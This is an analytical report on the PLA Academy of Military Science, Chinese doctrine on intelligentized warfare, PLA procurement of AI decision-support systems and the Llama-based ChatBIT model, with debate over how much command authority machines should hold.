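# The PLA Academy of Military Science and China's thinking on intelligentized warfare

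## The Academy of Military Science and its 2017 reorganization

The Academy of Military Science (军事科学院) in Beijing is the highest research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Chinese Communist Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The academy reports directly to that commission. Its researchers write doctrine, the internal guidelines for how forces should fight at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Since 2017 the academy has also housed several technical institutes, one of which works on AI.

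Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization equips forces with engines, armour, aircraft and ships. Informatization connects them through networks and sensors, so that commanders can direct them using data. Intelligentization (智能化) brings AI and related technologies into all the armed forces. The stages overlap, and the PLA is working on all three. In its July 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government described war as evolving toward informatized forms, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon" (cited in Masaaki Yatsuzuka's 2021 commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *China’s Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*). Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, wrote in China Brief's *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science* (2019) that the reforms then under way still aimed above all at "informationized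 local war". By this the PLA means joint operations using advanced technology, such as a blockade or an amphibious landing, against Taiwan or another regional adversary.

### What the academy does

The PLA founded the academy in March 1958 to develop a military "science" on Marxist foundations. Its scholars later looked more to foreign armed forces for lessons the PLA could use, especially to American campaigns with precision-guided weapons. The academy still works mainly on doctrine. Its staff also draft China's defense white papers, edit the journal *China Military Science* and produce their own editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a general treatise. The Central Military Commission assigns the academy research and receives its reports.

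The academy also has an advisory role outside the armed forces. Peking University's profile *军事科学院简介* (2021) describes it as one of the first institutions in a national pilot scheme for high-end think tanks, advising the Party's central leadership as well as the commission. The profile lists three duties: innovation in military theory, innovation in defense technology, and new ways of organizing military research. Before 2017, most of the academy's work would have fallen under only the first.

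Foreign writers often confuse the academy with two other PLA institutions. The National Defense University educates officers, with growing attention to joint operations, and publishes textbooks through its own press. It has no connection with the American university of the same name, where Wuthnow works. The National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and scientists and built the Tianhe-1 supercomputer. The academy takes some graduate students, but they receive their degrees elsewhere, and Wuthnow does not count the academy as part of the military education system.

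### The reorganization of 2017

Xi's military reforms came in two rounds. The first, in late 2015 and 2016, broke up the PLA's old general departments and created a new joint command structure. The second, in 2017, covered the schools and research bodies. That year the commission set up a steering committee on military scientific research to decide principles and priorities. According to Yatsuzuka, the committee directs research at the academy and at both universities, though the PLA has not published details of the committee's structure. A separate Science and Technology Commission, formed in 2016, handles work closer to weapons development.

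Press reports in 2017 described the steering committee as a copy of DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. At least one academy scholar, Yu Chuanxin of its center for military-civil fusion, doubted that the PLA should copy DARPA closely. Yu and Liu Zhiwei argued in a 2018 book that DARPA had trouble matching its projects to the different services' needs and passing its technology on to users.

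On July 19, 2017, Xi presented new flags to the academy and the two universities and told the academy to become a "world-class military scientific research institution". The academy's internal structure changed soon afterwards.

The largest step was the transfer of six institutes from the former general departments to the academy. They covered military medicine, systems engineering, defense technology innovation, chemical defense, defense engineering and military law. The academy merged its older, theoretical departments into two new bodies, the War Institute and the Military Political Work Institute. Within a few months, it had gone from a theoretical organization to one with eight institutes, five of them technical. It also had a graduate department, a center for evaluation and a center for military science information.

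The reformers also lowered the academy's bureaucratic grade by one level, from theater command leader to theater command deputy leader. Grade matters more than rank in the PLA, as the political scientist Taylor Fravel explains in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), a collection from the Washington think tank CSIS. The higher grade, directly below the commission, belongs to the heads of the services and the five regional commands, about 25 posts in all; the lower one covers about 145. However, the academy still reported directly to the commission, and the National Defense University was also downgraded by one level, so the change is weak evidence that the academy had lost favour.

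The choice of president fits the new structure. Yang Xuejun, then a lieutenant general, holds a doctorate in engineering and was chief designer of Tianhe-1. He had run the National University of Defense Technology since 2011. He replaced Zheng He, a ground forces general trained at a Russian combined-arms academy, who moved to the National Defense University.

AI entered the academy mainly through the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (国防科技创新研究院). Elsa Kania's *Minds at War* (U.S. National Defense University Press, 2020) describes separate research bodies within the institute for unmanned systems, artificial intelligence and "frontier" interdisciplinary work such as biotechnology and quantum technology. Wuthnow lists the institute among those that came over from the general departments, while Kania writes that the academy launched it. Both may be true if the academy built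 the new centers on an older base.

### Growth and civilian recruits

In May 2018 *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, reported that the academy had more than 3,300 research tasks under way, had newly recruited 20 "academicians" (members of China's national academies of science and engineering) and had sent more than 100 "high-end research reports" to higher authorities. The academy hired 120 young civilian technical experts in 2017 and began a second round of hiring in mid-2018. By 2021, according to the profile from Peking University, it had 25 academicians, three large national science facilities, six national key laboratories and more than 200 laboratories at the military, provincial or ministerial level.

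These numbers come from the academy itself or from friendly newspapers, and they measure size and activity. Much of the activity had little to do with how the PLA fights, such as one widely praised result, a diesel fuel made from coal.

The hiring is part of a wider policy, military-civil fusion, under which China draws civilian firms and universities into military research and supply. Xi's government made it a national strategy in 2015. According to Yatsuzuka, the policy arose because state arms companies and PLA laboratories formed a closed system, while AI and other technologies the PLA now wanted were advancing fastest outside it. By his figures, private money paid for a little under 80 percent of Chinese research and development. The government therefore simplified the permits that private firms need for military work, and in September 2017 it revised the rules on the PLA's civilian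 staff for the first time in 12 years, widening their duties and improving their pay.

The academy's systems engineering institute opened a joint center with an aerospace research academy, and the academy itself agreed to work with Guangzhou University on robotics and "intelligent manufacturing". Kai Lin Tay of the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimates that civilian recruitment rose sharply between 2018 and 2020. The innovation institute alone recruited 50 civilian researchers in 2020 and then added another 100. Yatsuzuka reads the increase partly as a sign of weakness, since it suggests that the PLA struggles to train such experts itself. He also doubts that such a closed organization can open up easily, and notes that private firms still worried about their intellectual property.

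### Theorists and engineers

The merger was meant mainly to bring the people who invent things closer to the people who write doctrine, rather than to add engineers and laboratories. As Wuthnow points out in *China Brief*, the transferred institutes already had their projects and would have continued them whichever organization ran them. Xi asked for "close integration of military theory and military S&T" in July 2017 and repeated the request when he inspected the academy in May 2018. Two months later, an academy scholar writing in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, called for "deep integration" and more quantitative analysis in theoretical work.

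The academy's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* shows why they thought this necessary. It contains almost nothing on AI, robotics, big data or quantum technology, apart from a brief mention of quantum computing as part of a worldwide change in military affairs. Some of these technologies were too new in 2013 for anyone to know their military uses. But Wuthnow also blames the organization, because the officers who drafted the regulations had little if any contact with PLA scientists, and even less with civilian ones.

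About eighteen months after the merger, he found that little had changed. People at the academy indicated that scholars still worked largely within their own communities, at scattered sites in and around Beijing, and had made little progress toward a shared way of working. Chinese military media praised many achievements but offered few examples of cooperation between institutes. The War Institute had opened a joint operations laboratory, which produced new models for simulating campaigns in computer-assisted wargames within months. The laboratory's work comes closest to what Xi had asked for, although only one institute carried it out.

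Wuthnow based his finding on conversations and press reports soon after the reorganization. He named three signs that outsiders could use to judge later progress: institutes moving to common sites, media praise for joint projects, and publications with authors from several institutes. No public study appears to have checked for them since. The later evidence concerns technical growth. Civilian hiring rose, and by 2024 academy researchers had adapted Meta's Llama language model for military use. Neither development shows whether the people who draft regulations now work with the people who build such systems. Wuthnow's description is therefore still the best available, but it is almost eight years old.

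It is also unclear who leads the academy in late 2026. Yang became a full general in December 2019, and Ling Huanxin became political commissar, the officer responsible for Party control, in June 2023. Public biographies still list both men in their posts, but that is weak evidence during the current purge of generals. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 41 of 47 recent full generals as purged or possibly purged, but names neither Yang nor Ling. Chinascope's *Does China Have Only Five Full Generals Left?* reports that only four full generals attended a promotion ceremony in December 2025, and neither man is on its list of attendees. That account draws on the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Party, and an officer can miss a ceremony for many reasons.

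### How much authority a text carries

Since outsiders can see so little of the academy's internal work, they depend on what it and other Chinese institutions publish. These texts differ greatly in weight. A rough order, from the most authoritative down, is this:

1. **Doctrinal regulations.** These tell the forces how to operate. Wuthnow expected the newest generation to be classified, so a foreign author who cites "PLA doctrine" on AI is usually citing something further down this list.
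2. **Defense white papers.** Academy staff draft them and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues them through its information office. They give the government's position, in general terms and with foreign readers in mind.
3. **Institutional books.** *The Science of Military Strategy* is the best known. Such a book is good evidence of what an institution teaches its officers, but it gives no orders.
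4. **Articles in *PLA Daily*.** An article there shows what military editors consider acceptable and worth discussing. It does not show that the commission has adopted the idea, and the paper's reports of achievements are partly publicity.
5. **Articles by individual scholars.** In December 2014, for example, Zhao Xiaozhuo of the academy praised Clausewitz for carrying Newtonian physics into military thought, and the American armed forces for building technology into doctrine. The argument anticipates the 2017 reform, but it was one scholar's essay. A prominent journal such as *Qiushi* lends an article more standing without turning it into policy.

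Procurement notices and job advertisements fall outside this order. Military-civil fusion obliges the PLA to tell companies and applicants what it needs, which it now does on two public websites, one for equipment and one for civilian posts. A procurement notice can be better evidence than an essay of what a particular unit wants to buy, though it contains nothing about doctrine.

The National Defense University produced the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which contains more on intelligentized warfare than the academy's 2013 edition. Xiao Tianliang edited the 2020 edition, the university's press published it, and Yatsuzuka describes it as a PLA textbook. The two institutions use the same title for separate series of books, and the most common attribution mistake, which foreign writers often make, is to credit the 2020 edition to the academy. Readers misled by this will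 mistake a university textbook for the view of the body that drafts the regulations.

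## The theory of intelligentized warfare

The two editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* also differ in the kind of war they describe. The academy's 2013 edition was still about informatized war. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), Masafumi Iida's study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, summarizes its argument. Materials, energy and information are the three elements of warfare, and mechanized armies had used the first two to destroy people and equipment. Future armies would win mainly by handling information better, fighting joint operations and using cyberattacks and other non-physical means to paralyze the enemy's chain of command. AI has almost no part in this argument. Later theorists kept the aim of paralysis but proposed using AI to achieve it.

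### From 2017 to 2026

Xi made intelligentization a task for the whole PLA on October 18, 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress that the armed forces would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Pang Hongliang of the National Defense University had already written about an intelligentized military revolution in *PLA Daily* in January 2016. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) collected 52 articles on the subject from Chinese newspapers published in the three years after Xi's speech, more than two-thirds of them from *PLA Daily*. Most of the 52 were written outside the Academy, though Academy authors wrote over a quarter.

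The National Defense University's 2020 textbook followed the 2019 white paper. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) calls the textbook a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. That claim is too strong for a textbook, because China's current strategic guidelines, which direct military planning, still define the prevailing form of war as informatized (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025, *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*).

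Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership body. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he asked for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xinhua's Chinese text describes this system as 智能化, or "intelligentized". He did not explain how it would fight, and much of the session concerned Party control and corruption.

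In August 2026 *China Military Science*, the academy's journal, published two articles on AI and command, though none of the authors named in press reports works at the academy. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote the first. According to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary of a Bloomberg report (2026), Zhu wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data and display the battle in real time, with algorithms producing the best plans and AI automating decisions. The second article, by a team from the same university and the National University of Defense Technology, is about helping commanders process information and make plans together with machines. Both articles continue a discussion that began almost a decade earlier.

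### What the term means

Most Chinese authors who write about intelligentized warfare never define it. Among the exceptions, Li Shijiang and colleagues, of the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, call it a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, of the same university's National Security College, defines it as integrated warfare that is built on networked devices and uses intelligentized weapons and matching strategies on land, at sea, in air and space, and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. The cognitive domain covers the perceptions and reasoning of commanders, soldiers and populations.

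Pollpeter and Kerrigan found three features that recur even where no definition is given. AI and autonomous systems are the main technology, human and machine intelligence work in combination, and AI is used in every military activity from command to logistics. The second feature most clearly distinguishes intelligentized war from informatized war, in which computers assist people. In intelligentized war, AI takes over some of the functions that people used to perform.

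### Speed, algorithms and data

The theory begins with the speed of decision and action in combat. The American strategist John Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, in which the faster side gains the advantage. *PLA Daily* (2021) put the length of this cycle at about three days in the Gulf in 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The last figure refers to drones that carry both the sensor and the weapon, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Even so, the conclusion PLA authors draw from such figures is plausible. Dong Jianmin argued in *China National Defense Daily* in 2019 that a vertical chain of command would fail once the situation changed faster than human staff could read the data.

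If both sides use AI to speed up this cycle, the contest becomes one between their software. Li Minghai called this the "algorithm game" (算法博弈) in January 2019. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield* (2019), he argued that the side with better algorithms will predict the course of a battle sooner and more accurately, find the best method of fighting, and so win "before the war". He expected quantum computers to produce new plans fast enough to keep upsetting the enemy's. Li also imagined a "cloud brain" that would connect scattered units, collect their information, help command them and reconfigure itself after a cyberattack, but he offered no concrete steps for building one.

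The Jamestown article describes Li as an analyst from *PLA Daily*, but the newspaper only published his work. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) identifies him as a senior colonel and deputy director of a center for war and crisis response at the National Defense University. The "algorithm game", though famous abroad, therefore came from a university teacher rather than the academy.

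Academy authors also wrote about the more mundane subject of military data, in a weekly series that the academy ran in *PLA Daily* from September to November 2019. Li Congying and Lu Bin wanted the PLA to standardize and centralize its databases, with common formats and open standards. In another article, Lei Shuai and Lu Bin called for tests of whether data were authentic and up to date. These proposals attracted less attention abroad than the algorithm game, but they come first in practice, because an algorithm can't predict a battle from records it can't read or that nobody has checked.

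### The enemy's mind

Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, whom the Jamestown Foundation article identifies only as "two Chinese researchers", proposed the idea of "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗). They expected future forces to fight first over who understands the battle better, by perceiving it faster and by damaging the enemy's perception of it. Cognitive confrontation would replace concepts of war that center on controlling land, sea or air.

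Other theorists have since named its goal "supremacy in intelligence" (制智权), the successor to air supremacy and information supremacy. In the narrow sense of the term, an attacker corrupts data, interferes with algorithms or disables computers so that enemy commanders misjudge the situation. In the wide sense, an attacker uses propaganda to influence a whole population, in peacetime as well as in war. Zhu's 2026 article describes cognitive warfare, in which he includes psychological warfare, as the basis of advanced combat power. Foreign readers therefore have to check whether an author who predicts that the cognitive domain will decide wars means jamming a radar network or running a disinformation campaign.

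### Unmanned forces and human-machine teams

The case for unmanned forces is partly economic. A drone needs no pressurized cockpit, its operator needs less training than a pilot, and engineers can copy a fully autonomous drone's software to other drones. Machines also withstand radiation and acceleration that would kill a crew. In a 2021 book, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng predicted three phases. In the first, which peaks around 2030, AI does routine work such as intelligence analysis. In the second, around the 2050s, drones and small swarms increasingly operate without their human commanders. In the third, which they did not date, AI with general abilities takes charge of whole formations. Other authors expect swarms and small mixed groups of people and machines to replace large ships and aircraft, with people moving to the rear as designers and commanders.

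Until then, people and machines will have to share the work, and 34 of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected discuss how. Xu Chunlei and two co-authors wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2020 of a "command brain" in which the machine becomes an extension of the commander's thinking rather than an external tool.

Three academy authors had already worked out a more usable division of labour. In April 2019 Yuan Yun, Gao Dongming and Zhang Yujun separated command into three levels:

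- **Tactical.** AI can take a central role and should hold command authority in air defense, missile defense and network defense, where human reactions are too slow. People should keep direct command where an action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment.
- **Campaign.** Commanders can hand over part of the work of planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources.
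- **Strategic.** People decide when to begin and end fighting and control any weapon that could cause mass casualties. AI only assists, however good it becomes.

At the tactical level, this goes beyond the paper's usual position that AI assists and a human commander makes the final decision, as Lim (2026) describes it in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

### Two operational concepts

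System destruction warfare adds to these ideas an account of what to attack. PLA theorists treat an armed force as an "operation system" (作战体系) of sensors, networks, command posts and weapons that depend on one another. An attacker can paralyze the system by striking a few critical nodes, such as radars and command posts, and disrupting the flow of information between them. The attacker may use missiles, cyberattacks, jamming or psychological pressure. The concept belongs to informatized war and does not require AI.

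Choosing the nodes is harder, because a modern force has thousands of connected parts and the important ones change as it moves. The PLA's answer is multi-domain precision warfare, which the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress describe as using big data and AI to quickly find weak points in an opponent's operation system, then striking them precisely with several services at once. Puranen and Kukkola say the PLA is "arguably" building a command network for this purpose, similar to the American project to connect every service's sensors and weapons.

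In this scheme, sensors and shared data reveal the opponent's system, and algorithms rank its nodes and propose a plan of attack. Unmanned swarms can reach many nodes at once at low cost. Cognitive attack targets the opposing commander as another node, perhaps the most valuable one. The human-machine team must approve and adjust the attack while the nodes are still there. Chinese authors seem to have practical uses like these in mind. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers and concludes that the PLA wants AI to improve its kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. The improvements are closer integration of the steps, information sharing across domains, cooperation among several AI agents, and better data transmission.

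### A worked example with invented timings

Suppose a force needs 30 minutes to find and strike a mobile radar. The timings below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 | 1 |
| Data fusion | 9 | 0.5 |
| Decision: staff draft options | 5 | 0.5 |
| Decision: commander approves | 5 | 5 |
| Strike | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **9** |

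AI cuts the chain from 30 minutes to nine, but the commander's approval still takes five. Approval's share of the total therefore rises from a sixth to more than half. In general, if AI makes the other 25 minutes of work *k* times faster, the chain lasts 5 + 25/*k* minutes, and approval takes up more than half of it once *k* exceeds 5. Better sensors or software cannot bring the total below five minutes, so a force that wants to go faster than that has to change what the commander does.

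The PLA could ask the commander to decide faster, which risks turning approval into a formality. It could let the machine act alone in some cases, as Yuan and colleagues at the academy proposed for missile defense. Or it could have the commander approve actions in advance, which Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) recommended in *PLA Daily* in November. Under their proposal, commanders would do most of the work of command before the fighting, by setting common rules of engagement and limits of authority, and many small decision centers would then act within them. Sheng, Liang and Song expect people to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to supervising and intervening ("on the loop"), and possibly out of the loop altogether.

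The example assumes that approval always takes five minutes. It might take less time with a clearer display, or more if there are several machine-made plans to choose from. But the pressure it illustrates doesn't depend on the exact figures, and it explains why theorists who insist on human command keep looking for exceptions.

### The argument for overtaking the United States

Many Chinese scholars see AI as a chance to overtake the American armed forces, and the National Defense University's 2020 textbook includes a version of the argument. Roughly, the argument is that AI changes what military power consists of, so existing strengths, such as large fleets of expensive ships and aircraft, count for less, and the first country to master the new form of war gains a large advantage. China could therefore "leap" from behind to the front, even if it had intelligentized only a small part of its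 forces.

Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey also argue that cheap robotic systems might let a weaker side "even the odds". Zhu similarly expects China to make relatively large strategic gains by investing fairly small sums in new weapons. Sheng and his co-authors add that intelligentized forces learn during a war, so the side that learns faster will pull further ahead the longer the war lasts.

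The weak point is the assumption that China will be first. Chinese scholars generally regard the United States as the leader in intelligentized warfare. American forces have already used AI to help plan an air campaign against Iran, while at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Internetua, citing Bloomberg. Mayer takes the 2020 textbook very seriously but expects chip controls and a rigid command culture to deny China a decisive edge in the short term. Sheng's argument that no fixed advantage lasts once forces keep learning also implies that a first mover may not stay ahead for long.

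Better software alone would not fix the weaknesses of the PLA's officers either. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make a decision. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that proposed AI as a remedy. For now, the overtaking argument is better evidence of Chinese theorists' hopes than of what will happen.

A comparison with Russia suggests that the technology alone does not explain the hope. Puranen and Kukkola studied Russian and Chinese military writing from 2014 to October 2024 and identified seven basic assumptions about AI in the Russian texts and six in the Chinese. Theorists in both countries expect autonomous weapons, faster command and a first-mover advantage, and both measure themselves against the United States. But the Russians mostly treat AI as a new tool for kinds of war they already know. They give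 it a supporting role in command, say little about reorganizing forces, and worry about its effect on nuclear deterrence. Chinese authors expect AI to change how armies are organized and the form of war itself, and they see more opportunity than threat. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may explain the difference. They worked from a selection of published texts and credit the academy's 2013 book to the National Defense University, so their findings are a better guide to Chinese debate in general than to the academy's views.

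### Vague terms, missing guidance and disagreement

A theory that covers every use of AI in every domain is hard to prove wrong. A supporter can count a cheap drone destroying a tank or a propaganda campaign lowering morale as intelligentized warfare. The definitions do not specify how much AI a force needs for the term to apply. The narrower proposals are more useful for planning because someone can check whether two databases share a format or whether a missile-defense system may fire without approval.

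China has published no strategy for military AI and no operational guidance for intelligentized warfare. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since the PLA's regulations are probably classified. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded in 2021 that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of the term, and they thought doctrine would have to wait until it did. Foreign readers sometimes treat newspaper essays as doctrine instead. In one such essay, the military author Chai Shan calls intelligentized air war inevitable. The Washington Times (2026) described it as an "internal Chinese military report", although *PLA Daily* had printed it the previous September. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which translated the article, saw in it "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", but it does not have the force of an order.

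The theorists also disagree about whether a new form of war is coming. Li Shijiang and his colleagues think it is, and compare AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Li Minghai agrees, but argues from the main method of production in each era, from handcraft to AI, which he says determines how people fight. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering takes a middle position, arguing that AI is a kind of information technology and that whether it brings a revolution depends on how far it develops. Outside the armed forces, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, think AI makes informatized forces more effective and strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers without upsetting nuclear stability. If they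 are right, China would gain from AI, but there would be no new era of war in which it could leap ahead.

Opinion is similarly split over how far machines will replace people. Most writers surveyed by Pollpeter and Kerrigan keep people in command, often citing the Maoist principle that people decide wars. A minority expect machines to take over completely because combat will become too fast and complex for people. Li Minghai's work contains both positions. He leaves decisions that call for creativity to people, but foresees neural networks one day making strategic decisions with no human involved.

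*PLA Daily* published his promise that algorithms will let a commander foresee the battle, but in November 2026 it also ran an article on uncertainty in command that cast doubt on this. According to the article, AI makes the battlefield more transparent, but uncertainty remains in every link of the chain of command and is now less visible.

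## AI decision-support systems and the human commander

A decision-support system is software that collects and interprets information and proposes options to a commander, who makes the decision. The American, Israeli and Ukrainian armed forces already have such systems. The PLA wants them too, and in buying them it has to decide how much of a commander's work a machine should do, which its theorists still argue about.

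### From raw data to a proposal

Decision-support systems take data from sensors, such as satellites, radar and sonar, and from people, who file intelligence reports and record each unit's fuel, ammunition and readiness. Some systems also collect news and social media posts. The software first looks for objects in each data stream, such as ships in a satellite image. It then fuses the streams by working out which image, radar contact and radio signal belong to the same ship. It uses the combined picture to estimate what the enemy will do next, and it may simulate several responses. The commander sees a map with warnings, a ranked list of targets or a few draft plans.

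Much of the analysis happens before the commander is involved, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in ten contacts in an area is a warship and the rest are merchant ships, so the odds that a new contact is a warship are 1 to 9. A radar return that a warship is six times as likely to produce as a merchant ship raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40 percent. An independent radio intercept of the same strength raises them to 36 to 9, or 80 percent. But if both reports trace back to a single sensor, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 40 percent. A commander who reads "80 percent" on a screen cannot easily tell that the system counted the same evidence twice.

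The PLA wants these systems partly for speed, since software can shorten almost every step of a strike except the commander's approval. Foreign analysts also cite its officers' lack of combat experience, as China last fought a war in 1979, against Vietnam. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy think tank, describes Chinese wargaming platforms, predictive models and algorithmic war planning as a substitute for that experience.

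### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The most detailed public evidence comes from procurement notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these notices out of a larger collection, and had the model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and compared the translations with the Chinese originals.

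The PLA notices discussed here cover command and targeting, cognitive operations, intelligence and surveillance, and communications and cyber operations. One very ambitious command request sought software to record the time, place and circumstances of certain kinds of events and predict "the future direction of such events". Another sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. For cognitive operations, the PLA requested an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace the faces of people in videos.

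Most of the targeting requests were for tools to find, locate and track targets, and a few were for tools to assess damage after a strike. In the American sequence that CSET uses for comparison, choosing a weapon and attacking come between those two stages. The requests were therefore mostly for tools that prepare a decision to fire, although a force with such tools could automate the decision later.

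Many of the notices had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and her colleagues infer that the PLA is running many cheap trials and expects little from any single one. The PLA also seems to be looking beyond its usual state suppliers, in line with military-civil fusion. But many notices required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies.

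The notices show demand, but not whether a company delivered a working product or whether any unit uses it. The collection leaves out classified purchases, which probably include some of the most important systems. CSET's definition of "AI-related" also includes data collection and some hardware, so not all 9,000 notices are for AI systems. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by category because many were vague or covered several tasks. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online. Outsiders therefore cannot check the quotations or tell which requests, if any, came from the academy.

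The notices are weaker evidence of why the PLA wants these systems. CSET's summary states as fact that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weak officers, but its list of findings says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the same three researchers, makes the stronger claim that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may use AI as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". A request for prediction software is consistent with that distrust, but an army that trusted its officers might buy the same software.

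### The academy's wargames and its Llama model

Decision-support software can compare two plans only if it has some estimate of how each would unfold. The PLA has fought no recent wars, so it has few combat records on which to base such estimates. Campaign simulations from the academy's joint operations laboratory can supply substitute data, but they reproduce their designers' assumptions about the enemy. No public source shows that the laboratory's models have become part of a working command system.

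Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* on an "AI commander" that holds supreme command in large virtual wargames and imitates the experience, thought patterns and even the flaws of human commanders. The project belongs to the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, though it is easily mistaken for the academy's work. Its developers confine it to the laboratory, and Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces.

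The academy's best-documented work with a language model is ChatBIT, which six researchers described in a Chinese paper in 2024. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) identify two of them, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, as coming from the academy's information research center and its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Other authors came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The two academy researchers are listed fourth and fifth, so ChatBIT is better described as a joint project than as the academy's own model.

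The team started from a version of Llama, the language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. It is uncertain which generation of Llama this was. Reuters calls it Llama 2 but gives the release date of the first Llama, February 2023. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2 but cites the paper on the first model.

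The researchers then trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. According to Cheung, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds small tables of numbers beside them. A typical table of parameters in a Llama model of this size has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation can adjust it with, for example, a 5,120-by-8 table and an 8-by-5,120 table, which together hold about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3 percent as many. A small university team can therefore afford to use the method.

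ChatBIT was built on Llama and already had its general training, so a small set of examples can teach it the vocabulary and style of a field, though they are unlikely to teach it sound military judgment. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of words and word fragments used to train most models, but that comparison applies to training a model from scratch.

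ChatBIT's claimed performance is modest. It beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on the standard measures BLEU and ROUGE, which score how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, not whether its advice would work in battle. The researchers also gave examples, including a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong. Cheung shows that the claim of being about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4 was made about Vicuna, though some readers of the Reuters account took it to be about ChatBIT.

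Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Its terms forbid military uses, but the company can do little to enforce them once someone has downloaded the model. The paper presented ChatBIT as a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions, and left command decisions for future work. It did not mention whether anyone had put the model into service.

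The PLA needs Llama less now that Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. CSET found requests to deploy models from one of these companies, DeepSeek. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek's models for intelligence work, because a Chinese defense contractor claimed to have supplied one. Neither account mentions the academy, and no later academy project using a Chinese model seems to be publicly known.

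### The official line on human command

Officially, human commanders still make the decisions. On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily* described AI as "a tool guided by human judgment" that can help with data analysis, simulation and planning, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The *PLA Daily* article argued, partly on practical grounds, that human commanders can respond to surprises and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI works within the limits of its algorithms and rarely produces an original idea. Other articles in the newspaper argue on moral and legal grounds that only a human being can bear responsibility for war.

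What this line rules out depends on what "decides" means. A person may approve each action (in the loop), only supervise and intervene (on the loop) or have no part in it (out of the loop). A decision-support system in the strict sense only gives advice, so the commander stays in the loop. The system for controlling 80 aircraft could hardly work that way, because one person cannot approve every movement. *PLA Daily* articles allow for this by letting commanders delegate limited autonomy to machines as long as they keep the authority to intervene, which is a much weaker condition than approving every strike.

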